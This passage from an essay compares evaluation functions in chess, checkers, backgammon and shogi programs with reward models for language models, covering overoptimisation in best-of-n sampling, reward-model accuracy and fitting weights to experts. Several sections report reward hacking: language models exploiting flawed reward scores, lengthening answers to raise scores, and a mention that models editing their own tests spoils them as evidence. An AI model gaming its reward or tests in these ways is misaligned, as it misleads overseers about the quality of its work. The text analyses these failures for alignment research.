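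Donald Beal got a similar result from a simpler model, reprinted in *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999). An example in the same style shows how the errors grow. Suppose every position has two moves and is either won or lost, and the formula is wrong about 10% of positions at random. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lose. A one-ply search will wrongly score it as won if the formula is wrong about either resulting position, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. If one move wins and the other loses, the search misses the win in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases. If both moves win, the error rate is 1%. In a tree with the same mixture of wins and losses at every level, these errors average 11.7%, compared with 10% for the formula alone. The average rises to 14.1% after two plies and 19.3% after four.

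The example assumes that the formula's errors are independent from one position to the next and as common deep in the tree as near the top. It also assumes that the true values of neighbouring positions are independent. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game invented by Judea Pearl in which the true values are independent in this way. The players start with a board of squares marked at random as wins or losses. They take turns cutting the remaining board into strips and keeping one, until a single square decides the game. With a large enough board, deeper search makes a player worse. When Nau changed only how the board was filled, so that neighbouring squares tended to resemble each other, deeper search helped again.

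Chess positions strongly resemble their neighbours in value. A chess program spends most of its search on bad moves, so one side is often so far ahead that another mistake won't change who is winning. When Beal added this clustering to his model, deeper search improved the decisions. He also checked the king and pawn against king endgame, where every position's exact value is known, and found enough clustering for search to help.

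Errors that become rarer with depth would also help. But Pearl calculated that a formula's accuracy would have to improve very strongly as the game went on to offset independent errors, and Kaindl saw no such improvement in chess formulas. In his account, scores do become more reliable when a position is quiet rather than in the middle of a fight. Exact knowledge also helps. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search did harm when the function could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

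Looking ahead sometimes does harm in real games too. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) studies the same problem in a newer kind of search, which samples many continuations and spends more time on those that look promising. It says the earlier study found the most harm where players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the formula can give only a few different scores. *Thinking Too Much* calls the harm from looking ahead a practical problem in finding routes across a map, where there is no opponent.

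A pass/fail reward is the coarsest possible score, and changing one word can make a correct answer wrong. Designers of general AI systems therefore can't assume that their systems meet the conditions that protect chess programs.

### Using the gap between two scores

If a formula scores a position at +0.3 and a deeper search returns −0.2, the formula was probably too optimistic by about half a pawn. This gap is an error signal that a program can compute without an expert or a finished game. (Samuel used it in the 1950s to adjust his checkers program's weights.)

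Stockfish uses the gap during play through a method called correction history. In simplified form, the program records the gap under some feature of the position, such as its arrangement of pawns, and averages it with earlier gaps recorded there. When the search meets another position with the same pawns, it adds part of this average to the evaluation. If the neural network that evaluates positions tends to overrate a certain pawn structure, the program can compensate within a single game without changing the network. The Chess.com blog post *Stockfish 18* (counterdepth, 2026) reports that the program's processor cores now share their corrections.

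The method can find only errors that show up within the search. Some positions are drawn because the side with more pieces has no way to break through. In these positions, every line the program examines ends with the material advantage intact, so the static score and the searched score agree and both are wrong. A reader of Friedel's article posted such a position in 2020 and reported that most engines still failed to detect that the side far ahead in material couldn't win.

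A reward model's score has the same weakness if we check it only against the model's other scores, because agreement between them shows that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate.

### Why more choice favours overrated options

Suppose several candidates are equally good, and each one's score has a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A program that picks the highest score picks the candidate with the most positive error. On average, the best of 10 scores is too high by about 1.5, the best of 100 by about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2.

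Economists call this the winner's curse. When bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated it.

Overrating alone doesn't make it harmful to choose from more candidates. Suppose the candidates really differ, and their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's lead is then real and half is luck. The best of 10 has a score of 2.2 and a quality of 1.1, and the best of 100 has a score of 3.5 and a quality of 1.8. The gap between score and quality grows, but the quality still rises.

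In chess, the bias can even be useful. Beal reports that search improves play when the "evaluation" consists of random numbers. This is probably because a player with 40 legal moves picks from more numbers than a player with 20, and so can expect a higher maximum (2.2 instead of 1.9 if the numbers follow a standard normal distribution). The search therefore tends to favour positions with many moves, which is Slater's mobility advantage, without being programmed to count moves.

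Quality falls as the number of candidates grows only if the highest-scoring candidates are bad more often than those with slightly lower scores. Rare exploits are enough to cause this. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a reward model ranks correct answers above ordinary wrong ones. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores higher than any correct one. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers is correct is then 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

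| Answers to choose from | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is correct | 30% | 76% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 60% |

A test of this reward model on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably find little wrong with it. It works almost perfectly when choosing among 16 answers. With 512, there is a 40% chance that at least one answer is an exploit, and the reward model picks an exploit whenever one is present.

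### Best-of-n sampling

Developers use this procedure with real language models and call it best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the quality of the chosen answer often rises and then falls, while its score keeps rising. The decline is an example of overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving.

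Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in a 2022 paper on scaling laws for overoptimisation. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models on its preferences. They could then measure how much selecting answers with one of the trained models raised the scores those answers got from the first model. Later experiments have often used the same setup.

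Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out what shapes the curve can have. They rank all possible answers by their proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, the expected quality of the best of n is

∫₀¹ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest ranks as n increases. With 10 answers, the pick comes from the top 5% of possible answers 40% of the time, and with 50, 92% of the time. For large n, the quality of the pick depends almost entirely on whether the reward model is right about the few answers it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues proved that the expected quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Once it starts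 to fall after a peak, generating more answers will not raise it again.

One remedy is therefore to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Another is to choose less greedily, picking answer i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 5, three answers with proxy scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 have chances of 6%, 17% and 77%.

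In one experiment, the researchers made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the softer choice with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than picking the top score. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward everywhere, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. Both remedies need some true scores for calibration, and these may have to come from a stronger, more expensive judge.

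Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried a remedy that doesn't need true scores. Their reward model should be fairly accurate on ordinary answers and less accurate on strange ones, so they penalised strange answers. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to a set of school mathematics problems to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's predictions are worse on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. They call this caution because robots that explore for novelty often receive the same kind of error as a bonus.

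They tested it with a small language model on three sets of problems. For each way of choosing, the table gives the highest percentage accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
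| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The reward model cut accuracy on the reasoning problems from 17% to less than 2%. The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics and about half of it on the reasoning problems. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the best method on the two sets that differed from the network's training problems ignored the reward and returned the answer that looked most ordinary. Part of the reason may be that this particular reward model had little to contribute on those sets. The result also suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers, whatever their scores.

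Caution has the same drawback as the worst-case planning in "Inverse Reward Design", which would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The penalty can't distinguish a brilliant unusual answer from an exploit. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method, which penalises all unusual answers equally because it keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the model's normal output. Their own method is less strict, but it would still struggle with a problem that needs an original solution.

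### Discarding lines too early

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, whereas verifier-guided search uses a second model, the verifier, to score partial solutions and continues only the highest-scoring ones. This saves work if the verifier is right. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the method beat repeated sampling, which generates many separate solutions, when the number of candidates was small. As the number grew, the lead shrank until repeated sampling did better. More of the problems then had valid partial solutions among the candidates, but the verifiers failed to select them.

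Chess programmers had learned to distrust this kind of pruning. Some early programs used a quick evaluation to discard most moves in every position and searched the rest deeply. A mistake near the start of a line could then remove the winning move from the search. According to Marsland, Cray Blitz, the world champion program of 1983, began this way, but its programmers decided that the time saved often wasn't worth the risk, and they switched to examining every move when they got a faster computer. Language models can't examine every possible next sentence because there are far too many, but they can keep some lines that the verifier scores poorly, as repeated sampling in effect does.

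### When more computation corrects a proxy

Minimax search and best-of-n sampling both maximise a flawed score over many options, yet searching deeper made Belle far stronger, while drawing more samples can make a language model perform worse. Each extra ply gave Belle information that didn't depend on its evaluation function, because the rules of chess determined which moves were legal, which pieces were captured and whether the king was in checkmate. Sampling another 100 answers from a language model adds 100 more reward model scores but no new information about which answers are right.

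Quiescence search also tends to end at positions where the formula is most reliable, whereas best-of-n with a large n tends to pick answers with the most extreme scores, which are often unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Minimax has the further advantage of accounting for an opponent. White can reach an overrated position only if Black has no better alternative by the same scores, and best-of-n has no such check on its choice. Finally, a chess program searches again after every move. Berliner's program detected one move later that its bishop was still trapped, although by then it had lost a pawn.

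So a designer who plans to use more computation to optimize a proxy should ask whether the extra steps provide information independent of that proxy. If a computer can check a complete proof exactly, generating more candidate proofs can only help, apart from the extra computation required. If a model can run the code it has written, the output provides information that a reward model could miss when reading the code. But test results are no longer independent evidence if the model can edit the tests. When only the proxy is available, more selection is safe up to a point, but the designer can't find that point from the proxy's scores alone.

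A few hundred answers with known outcomes are often enough to estimate that point. The designer plots the true success rate against n and stops where the curve turns. This test takes little compute and can also warn of problems before training, which searches against a fixed reward model too, but over ways of behaving instead of finished answers. Khalaf and colleagues note that a close relative of best-of-n, with a random n, nearly reproduces the ideal result of the usual training objective, which maximises the reward while penalising distance from the original model. A reward model that fails with 64 answers to choose from is therefore unlikely to withstand long training. One that passes may still fail, because training can make common an exploit that appears in none of the first 10,000 answers.

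## Fitting weights to expert choices

Stopping best-of-n sampling at the right point limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't correct the score. To do that, a designer has to know which options it ranks wrongly. In games, the designer can learn this from records of expert play. A master who picks one of 30 legal moves has in effect judged the resulting position to be better than the 29 alternatives. If the evaluation function ranks one of those 29 higher, a programmer who trusts the master can adjust the weights until the order changes.

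Masters don't have to explain their choices for weights to be fitted to them. Browne couldn't give Friedel a rule for telling which squares mattered, but many of the choices he made in his games must have depended on that judgment.

### Samuel's book learning

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported an improved form of what he called book learning. The program worked through published games by strong players and assumed that the book's move was always best. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Samuel judged each feature by how often its value was higher for an alternative than for the expert's move. A simple measure of this kind is (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of alternatives with a lower value than the expert's move and H is the number with a higher value. If mobility is lower after 600 of the alternatives and higher after 400,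 the measure is 0.2, which suggests a small positive weight.

The 1967 program also replaced the weighted sum with signature tables, which store a learned number for each combination of values in a small group of features. The importance of one feature could then depend on the others. Samuel thought the new methods were much better than the old ones, although the program still couldn't outplay masters.

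Samuel withdrew that judgment in an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983). After a promising start, even players below master strength discovered basic limitations in the program and led it into lines it played very badly. He doesn't say what these lines had in common. One likely cause of the bad play is that book games contain only positions strong players allow, so they provide no evidence about other positions.

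Samuel was also unhappy with how the program learned. In any one position it credited or debited all its features more or less indiscriminately, relying on many examples to move the weights in the right direction on average. He called its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the procedure's merit.

People also learn from experts who explain the reasons for a move. Samuel's program had never learned this way, and he now considered that a serious omission. Masters had always struggled to justify their moves to him, because a position usually has no winning move, only several that are less bad than the others. He therefore proposed asking them why the rejected moves were bad. The answer is often obvious, and there are many more bad moves than good ones to ask about. Masters are also rarely asked this, so they are less likely to have a stock answer that has replaced the real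 reason.

### Deep Thought's 868 games

Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor from Carnegie Mellon, was the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, as Campbell and colleagues note. In the spring of 1988, the year of that win, its developers wrote a program to fit the roughly 100 weights in its evaluation function to 868 grandmaster games.

Nobody knows the correct score O(P) for every position P, so the team had to construct targets. If the scores were known, finding the weights would be a standard least-squares problem. The evaluation E(P) is a weighted sum, so minimising the total of (O(P) − E(P))² only requires solving a set of linear equations, one per weight.

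The team first fitted the weights to the scores that Deep Thought gave with Murray Campbell's initial guesses. This returned the same weights, which was a useful check on the mathematics. They then shifted the targets towards the masters' choices. They treated the winner of each game as the authority and discarded the loser's moves, along with the first few moves of the opening. For every legal move in the remaining positions, they used a three-ply search followed by a quiescence search to find the position the move would lead to, and took the features for the fit from that position.

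An early version raised the target for the master's move by a fixed amount and lowered the other targets by the same total. For example, with 20 legal moves, if the master's move gained 19 points, each of the others lost 1. When the team raised only the master's move, the scores became inflated. With the balanced targets, the team solved for new weights and repeated the process until the number of positions in which the master's move scored highest stopped increasing.

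Some disagreements have nothing to do with the weights. If a master plays a move because it wins a knight, the fit may wrongly attribute the choice to other features of the resulting position. The team therefore ignored any move that changed the score by more than half a pawn.

The procedure increased agreement with the masters, but Deep Thought didn't play much better. The team concluded that agreeing with masters and playing well were not really the same goal. One reason may be that counting agreements gives the same weight to a choice between two equally good moves as to a choice between a good move and a blunder. Another reason was probably the shallow search used for tuning. Deep Thought looked at least nine plies ahead in real games, but the team could search only three when tuning, and they noticed that deeper searches produced better weights.

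They next tried several formulas that made the size of the correction depend on the size of the error. One formula made the smallest corrections for the largest errors. They reasoned that a program that misjudges a position badly is probably missing a concept, so forcing the existing weights to fit that position will only cause errors elsewhere. Deep Thought's play began to improve, which the team measured mostly with self-play matches.

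But the scores of good and bad moves were also moving closer together. Deep Thought agreed with more of the masters' moves and played slightly better, but it became more erratic, perhaps because a small error was now enough to change its choice. The range of scores had narrowed because of how the fit balanced the features against each other, not simply because the weights had shrunk. The team added another correction to keep the scores spread out.

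The weights that played best usually came after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, while agreement with the experts' moves typically peaked after 20 to 30. This looks like overoptimisation, with agreement as the proxy and playing strength as the true goal. Some of it may have been overfitting, because certain features came up so rarely in the 868 games that a few moves could determine their weights. The team learned not to tune every weight at once.

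Fitting could also produce chess knowledge that nobody had put in. When the team fitted the bonus for advancing a pawn square by square, it came out larger near the centre and tapered off towards the far end of the board. Campbell recognised known chess principles in the results, although they made little difference to Deep Thought's strength. Anantharaman, another member of the team, later published algorithms for maximising agreement with masters in a software version of Deep Thought.

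### Comparing instead of scoring

The Deep Thought team's fitting method required target scores, so they had to construct them. At about the same time, Tesauro found a way to train a backgammon network without target scores, which he described in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*.

Tesauro's earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Scoring every legal move, including the hopeless ones, takes an expert a very long time, but a network that never sees hopeless moves tends to score everything highly. Experts also don't naturally think in scores. Tesauro therefore showed the new network two positions, one the expert had chosen and one the expert had rejected, and trained it to output 1 or 0 depending on which was better.

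A network that only compares positions might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro ruled this out by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. Because numbers have a consistent order, the rankings can't form a cycle. Either half can also score a position by itself, so it can serve as an evaluation function.

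The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. In the largest and most difficult category of positions, the new network chose his move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the old one, although it had 300 weights instead of 8,000. The complete program won 64% of its games against Gammontool, the best commercial program available, up from 59%. Against Tesauro it won about 42%, up from an estimated 35%. The old program had blundered in about every second game, often for no apparent reason. The new one made fewer serious mistakes, and Tesauro could understand the ones it made.

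He later adapted comparison training to chess, where it helped to set Deep Blue's weights for the pawns sheltering the king. In *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, Hoki and Kaneko (2014) point out that Tesauro doesn't explain the procedure in his account or say whether the weights were adjusted automatically. Deep Blue is therefore weak evidence that the method works on a large scale.

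### Forty million weights

Hoki and Kaneko's own work on shogi is much better evidence. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Material matters less than in chess, so a program's strength depends more on the rest of its evaluation function.

For every expert move and every alternative to it, their method calculates

T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(ax)),

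where x is the score after the expert's move minus the score after the alternative, both from a shallow search. It then looks for weights that make the total as small as possible. In their experiments, *a* was 0.0273 and a pawn was worth about 120 points. If the expert's move is 100 points ahead, T is 0.06. If the two moves are level, T is 0.5, and if the expert's move is 100 points behind, T is 0.94. The total is therefore close to a count of the alternatives that the program wrongly prefers. An exact count would be hard to minimise, because a small change in a weight usually leaves it the same and so gives no hint about which way to go.

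Expert choices determine the order of positions but not the scale of their scores, since doubling every weight changes no decision. When Hoki and Kaneko used Tesauro's method to fit the values of the 13 types of shogi piece, the proportions between the values settled after about 100 rounds, but the values themselves kept growing. In their own method, they fixed the sum of the piece values at 6,500. The Deep Thought team had needed their correction for a related reason, which was that a master's choice doesn't show how far apart two scores should be.

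The full evaluation function had more than 40 million weights, most for arrangements of a king and two other pieces on particular squares. The training set consisted of about 4.5 million moves, mostly by professionals, which gave 368 million comparisons. Because many arrangements are rare, Hoki and Kaneko added a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. Without it, agreement with the training games kept rising, but agreement with a separate set of games began to fall after about 50 rounds. With the penalty, 96% of the weights were zero.

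The fitted program chose the expert's move in only 37% of the test positions, but it was very strong. Even a version with far fewer weights won 59% of its games against a largely hand-tuned program, up from 11%. Tesauro's method never got above 20% with the same features. Hoki's program, Bonanza, won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 and 2013, and no program with a conventional handwritten evaluation function finished in the top five between 2009 and 2013.

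Playing strength rose along with agreement, so the mismatch the Deep Thought team found is not inevitable. Hoki and Kaneko had over 50 times as many games, a penalty against overfitting and a fixed scale, and it's hard to tell which of these mattered most. Their results do support the Deep Thought team's observation about search depth. When they fitted only the piece values, the correlation between quality of fit and Elo rating was 0.60 with one-ply searches and 0.86 with two-ply searches. They also added 39,312 weights to Crafty, a chess program whose evaluation was already well tuned, and got a much smaller improvement.

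### Preferences between answers

Developers fit reward models in much the same way. A rater compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of preferring answer 1 is

p = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, training minimises log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice. The Elo formula describes the same curve on a different scale. So does Hoki and Kaneko's T, which with *a* set to 1 is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the expert didn't make.

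| Lead of the chosen option | Hoki and Kaneko's T, with *a* = 1 | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 4.02 |

As a disagreement gets worse, T levels off at 1, so a comparison that the evaluation function gets badly wrong has almost no influence on the weights, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing, so the worst disagreements have the most influence. The Deep Thought team debated the same choice when they decided how strongly to correct large errors. Giving large errors more influence makes sense if the labels are reliable, but it also lets a few mislabelled pairs do more harm.

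The Bradley–Terry loss also depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt doesn't change it, so the same score can mean different things for different prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent recipe for training a language model, still uses a reward model of this kind but warns that its scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

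The main difference from chess is that raters choose the answer that looks better and usually never find out whether it was good advice. Chess masters choose moves in order to win, and they became masters by winning. The Deep Thought team went further and used only the winner's moves from each game. If a rater prefers an answer with a hidden error, nothing like a lost game counts against that choice.

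The shogi comparisons also cover a wider range of options. Each expert move was preferred to about 80 alternatives on average, including absurd ones, because the rules determine the complete list of legal moves. A rater typically compares two answers, and both may be fairly sensible. Tesauro's warning about hopeless moves therefore applies to reward models, because a model trained on few strange, bad answers may not learn to give them low scores.

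### Accurate reward models that teach badly

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it ranks answers in the same order as people or another trusted source. This is much like the Deep Thought team's count of agreements with masters. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examined whether accuracy predicts how good a language model trained with the reward model will be.

In best-of-n sampling, more accurate reward models tend to produce better results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2, which measures accuracy.

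Accuracy was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, the least accurate ones did poorly, but beyond a moderate level extra accuracy made little difference. Some of the most accurate reward models often failed to improve the language model because their developers had built them from a different base model. They concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model instead of reusing the model itself.

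How well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its tests of individual users' preferences predict results better than other benchmarks do.

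*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best chatbot, but reward models with higher benchmark scores didn't always produce better chatbots, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score. The language model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but answer length was much more stable with the largest.

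*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy can mislead. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning favours above-average answers, so the best answer gets a push of 0.4. If the scores were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the ranking would be just as accurate, but the push would be only 0.01. Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this example, but a reward model can have widely spread scores overall and still give nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write.

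Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the variance of these scores is low, however accurate the reward model is. They tested this on a small language model, using a separate, high-quality reward model to represent people's true preferences. One of the other reward models ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. It improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that spread their scores out more but ranked only about 60–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first few passes through the data, training with some of these inaccurate reward models worked better than training directly with the high-quality one.

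The advantage may not last, since with longer training the true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the answers did not improve correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted early improvement.

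Low variance resembles Deep Thought's bunched scores, and the remedy is similar: spread the scores out. A chess program plays the top-scoring move however small its lead, and best-of-n sampling works the same way, so only the order of the scores matters unless errors or rounding change it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

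It also matters which answers the reward model gets wrong. According to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, an error usually does no harm if the misjudged answer still scores below the language model's current average, because training won't encourage it. Some errors help. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer worth 1 point 1% of the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 points 30% of the time, and answers worth −1 point otherwise. Its average is −0.44. In a simplified model of training, the push on each answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average, which comes to 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one.

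The language model therefore comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so training does very little to steer the model towards anything better. If the reward model had wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, only the excellent answer would have been above average, and the model would have learned it directly. Shang and colleagues proved that scoring a mediocre answer correctly can delay learning the excellent one for an arbitrarily long time.

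They saw the same effect when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. If it already followed one much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while giving a point only for following both could teach it both. Benjamin's half-credit for blocked rooks stopped Deep Blue from rushing to collect full credit, but here half-credit could stop the language model from ever learning to follow both instructions. In some other cases, half-credit worked better.

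Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores many of the harmless errors. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but across 13 reward models and four language models, its correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore can't rely on accuracy to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. They should measure accuracy and variance on answers from the language model they plan to train, then test the trained model itself. The Deep Thought team likewise had to use self-play matches to compare sets of weights.

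### Experts' mistakes and missing features

Fitting to expert choices can cope with many random mistakes. If half the experts who misjudge a position rate it too high and the other half too low, their errors largely cancel out. Hoki and Kaneko tested how much the quality of the experts matters by fitting their largest set of weights to fast games between amateurs at five levels. Each resulting program then played against the version fitted to the main collection of mostly professional games.

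| Amateurs' ratings | Games won against the version fitted to the main collection |
|---|---|
| 1010–1279 | 33% |
| 1280–1489 | 35% |
| 1490–1769 | 39% |
| 1770–2049 | 43% |
| 2050 and above | 42% |

By the Elo formula, the program fitted to the weakest amateurs' games was only about 120 points weaker than the main version. This small gap overstates how well the method tolerates weak examples, because every program started from weights that Hoki and Kaneko had already fitted to the main collection. Programs fitted to better examples were still stronger overall.

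Mistakes that experts share don't cancel out. If every master in one period overrated an attack, a program fitted to their games would overrate it too, and more games from that period would only make it fit the error more precisely. A deeper search might still reveal that the attack fails, but a reward model gives a language model no such check. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to prefer them too, and perfect accuracy in predicting the raters' choices will only show that it has learned their bias.

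Missing features cause a different problem. Suppose masters avoid putting a bishop where pawns can trap it, and the program has a feature for bishops near the edge of the board but none for trapped bishops. The fit will probably penalise all bishops near the edge, including safe ones. Hoki and Kaneko reduced this problem by supplying millions of simple features, so that nobody had to think of each useful combination. This only works if there are enough expert choices to set the weights, and if some combination of the features captures what the experts were responding to.

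Large neural networks can learn many features themselves, but they can also learn a substitute for what raters value if it predicts the raters' choices. For example, a network may reward length instead of thoroughness, because thorough answers tend to be long. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't separate the two. Developers need pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough, and they won't know to collect them unless they already suspect the problem.

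Samuel's question about rejected moves could help here. A rater who explains that an answer is bad because it repeats itself gives the developer information that isn't in the choice alone. But raters can't explain errors they haven't noticed, so correcting those errors requires other evidence, such as what happened to people who relied on the answer.

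## Learning from results and self-play

A game program can find out what its choices led to by playing games to the end, including thousands against itself. The rules determine each result, so no master or rater has to judge the games. But each game gives only one result, while the evaluation function scores dozens of positions along the way. To learn from a loss, the program has to work out which of those scores were wrong.

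### Alpha and Beta

Samuel's 1959 checkers program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same evaluation function for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel needed this drastic step because Alpha could get stuck with mediocre weights that no small change would improve.

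The result of a game therefore decided only whether to keep a set of weights. To adjust them during a game, Alpha needed faster feedback, and the only measure available was the evaluation function Samuel was trying to improve. He called this a "logical difficulty". He got around it by training the function on scores from the search, since a crude formula becomes more reliable when the program looks ahead before applying it.

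At each turn, Alpha compared its saved score for the previous position with the score a search returned for the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was +4 and the search returned +7, delta was +3 and the saved score was presumably too low, so Alpha gave more weight to features that had raised it and less to features that had lowered it. A negative delta meant that the saved score had been too high or that Alpha had chosen a bad move, and Alpha adjusted the weights in the opposite direction.

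Alpha made these corrections indirectly. For each feature, it kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. The feature with the highest correlation got the largest weight, and the others got that weight divided by a power of two, with larger divisors for lower correlations. For example, a feature with a third of the highest correlation got an eighth of the largest weight. Alpha used only 16 of the 38 features at a time. A feature that repeatedly had the lowest correlation went to the back of a reserve list, and the next feature on the list replaced it.

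### The term that learning couldn't change

Samuel described the aim as making the score of the current position look like the score at the end of the probable line of play. He pointed out in a footnote that a program could achieve this perfectly by counting the squares on the board. The count is always 64, so the two scores would never differ and there would be nothing to correct. Such a program would also have no basis for choosing one move over another.

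Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage, with a value that learning couldn't alter. Players lose pieces during a game, so a score that includes them has to change. The other features can then reduce delta only by predicting those changes. The fixed piece term therefore defined the program's task and also gave the program something to test its predictions against.

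However, training tuned the weights of the other features mainly to predict gains in pieces, not wins. In checkers the two usually go together, but a program trained this way is likely to undervalue a sacrifice whose benefit lies beyond the search depth. Similarly, a designer who fixes one trusted term in a general AI system's reward should expect the rest of the system to adapt to that term, including the ways in which it differs from the real goal.

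### Oscillations and blunders

Alpha's learning was unstable at first. In its first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed. Opponents came to call the program a better-than-average player, but Alpha lost five of the last seven games against Beta.

Samuel traced the instability to several causes. One of the earliest was that Alpha compared new scores with old scores it had calculated before its latest change of weights. Part of the difference therefore came from the change in weights, and Alpha was adjusting its weights partly in response to its own earlier adjustments. Samuel compared the resulting oscillations to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback. To correct the problem, Alpha had to recalculate the old score with the new weights before saving it.

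One lucky move could give a new feature a perfect correlation, so Samuel made the program treat each new feature as if it had already been used 16 times with zero correlation. He also introduced new features a quarter as often as before.

Bad play by the opponent also distorted Alpha's learning. If the opponent gave away a piece, delta jumped, and Alpha credited whatever features its previous position happened to have. Samuel therefore made the corrections milder when delta was positive, adjusting only the features that had pulled against the overall score, such as those that had lowered a positive score. When delta was negative, Alpha still adjusted all the contributing features, because a falling score was more likely to result from its own errors.

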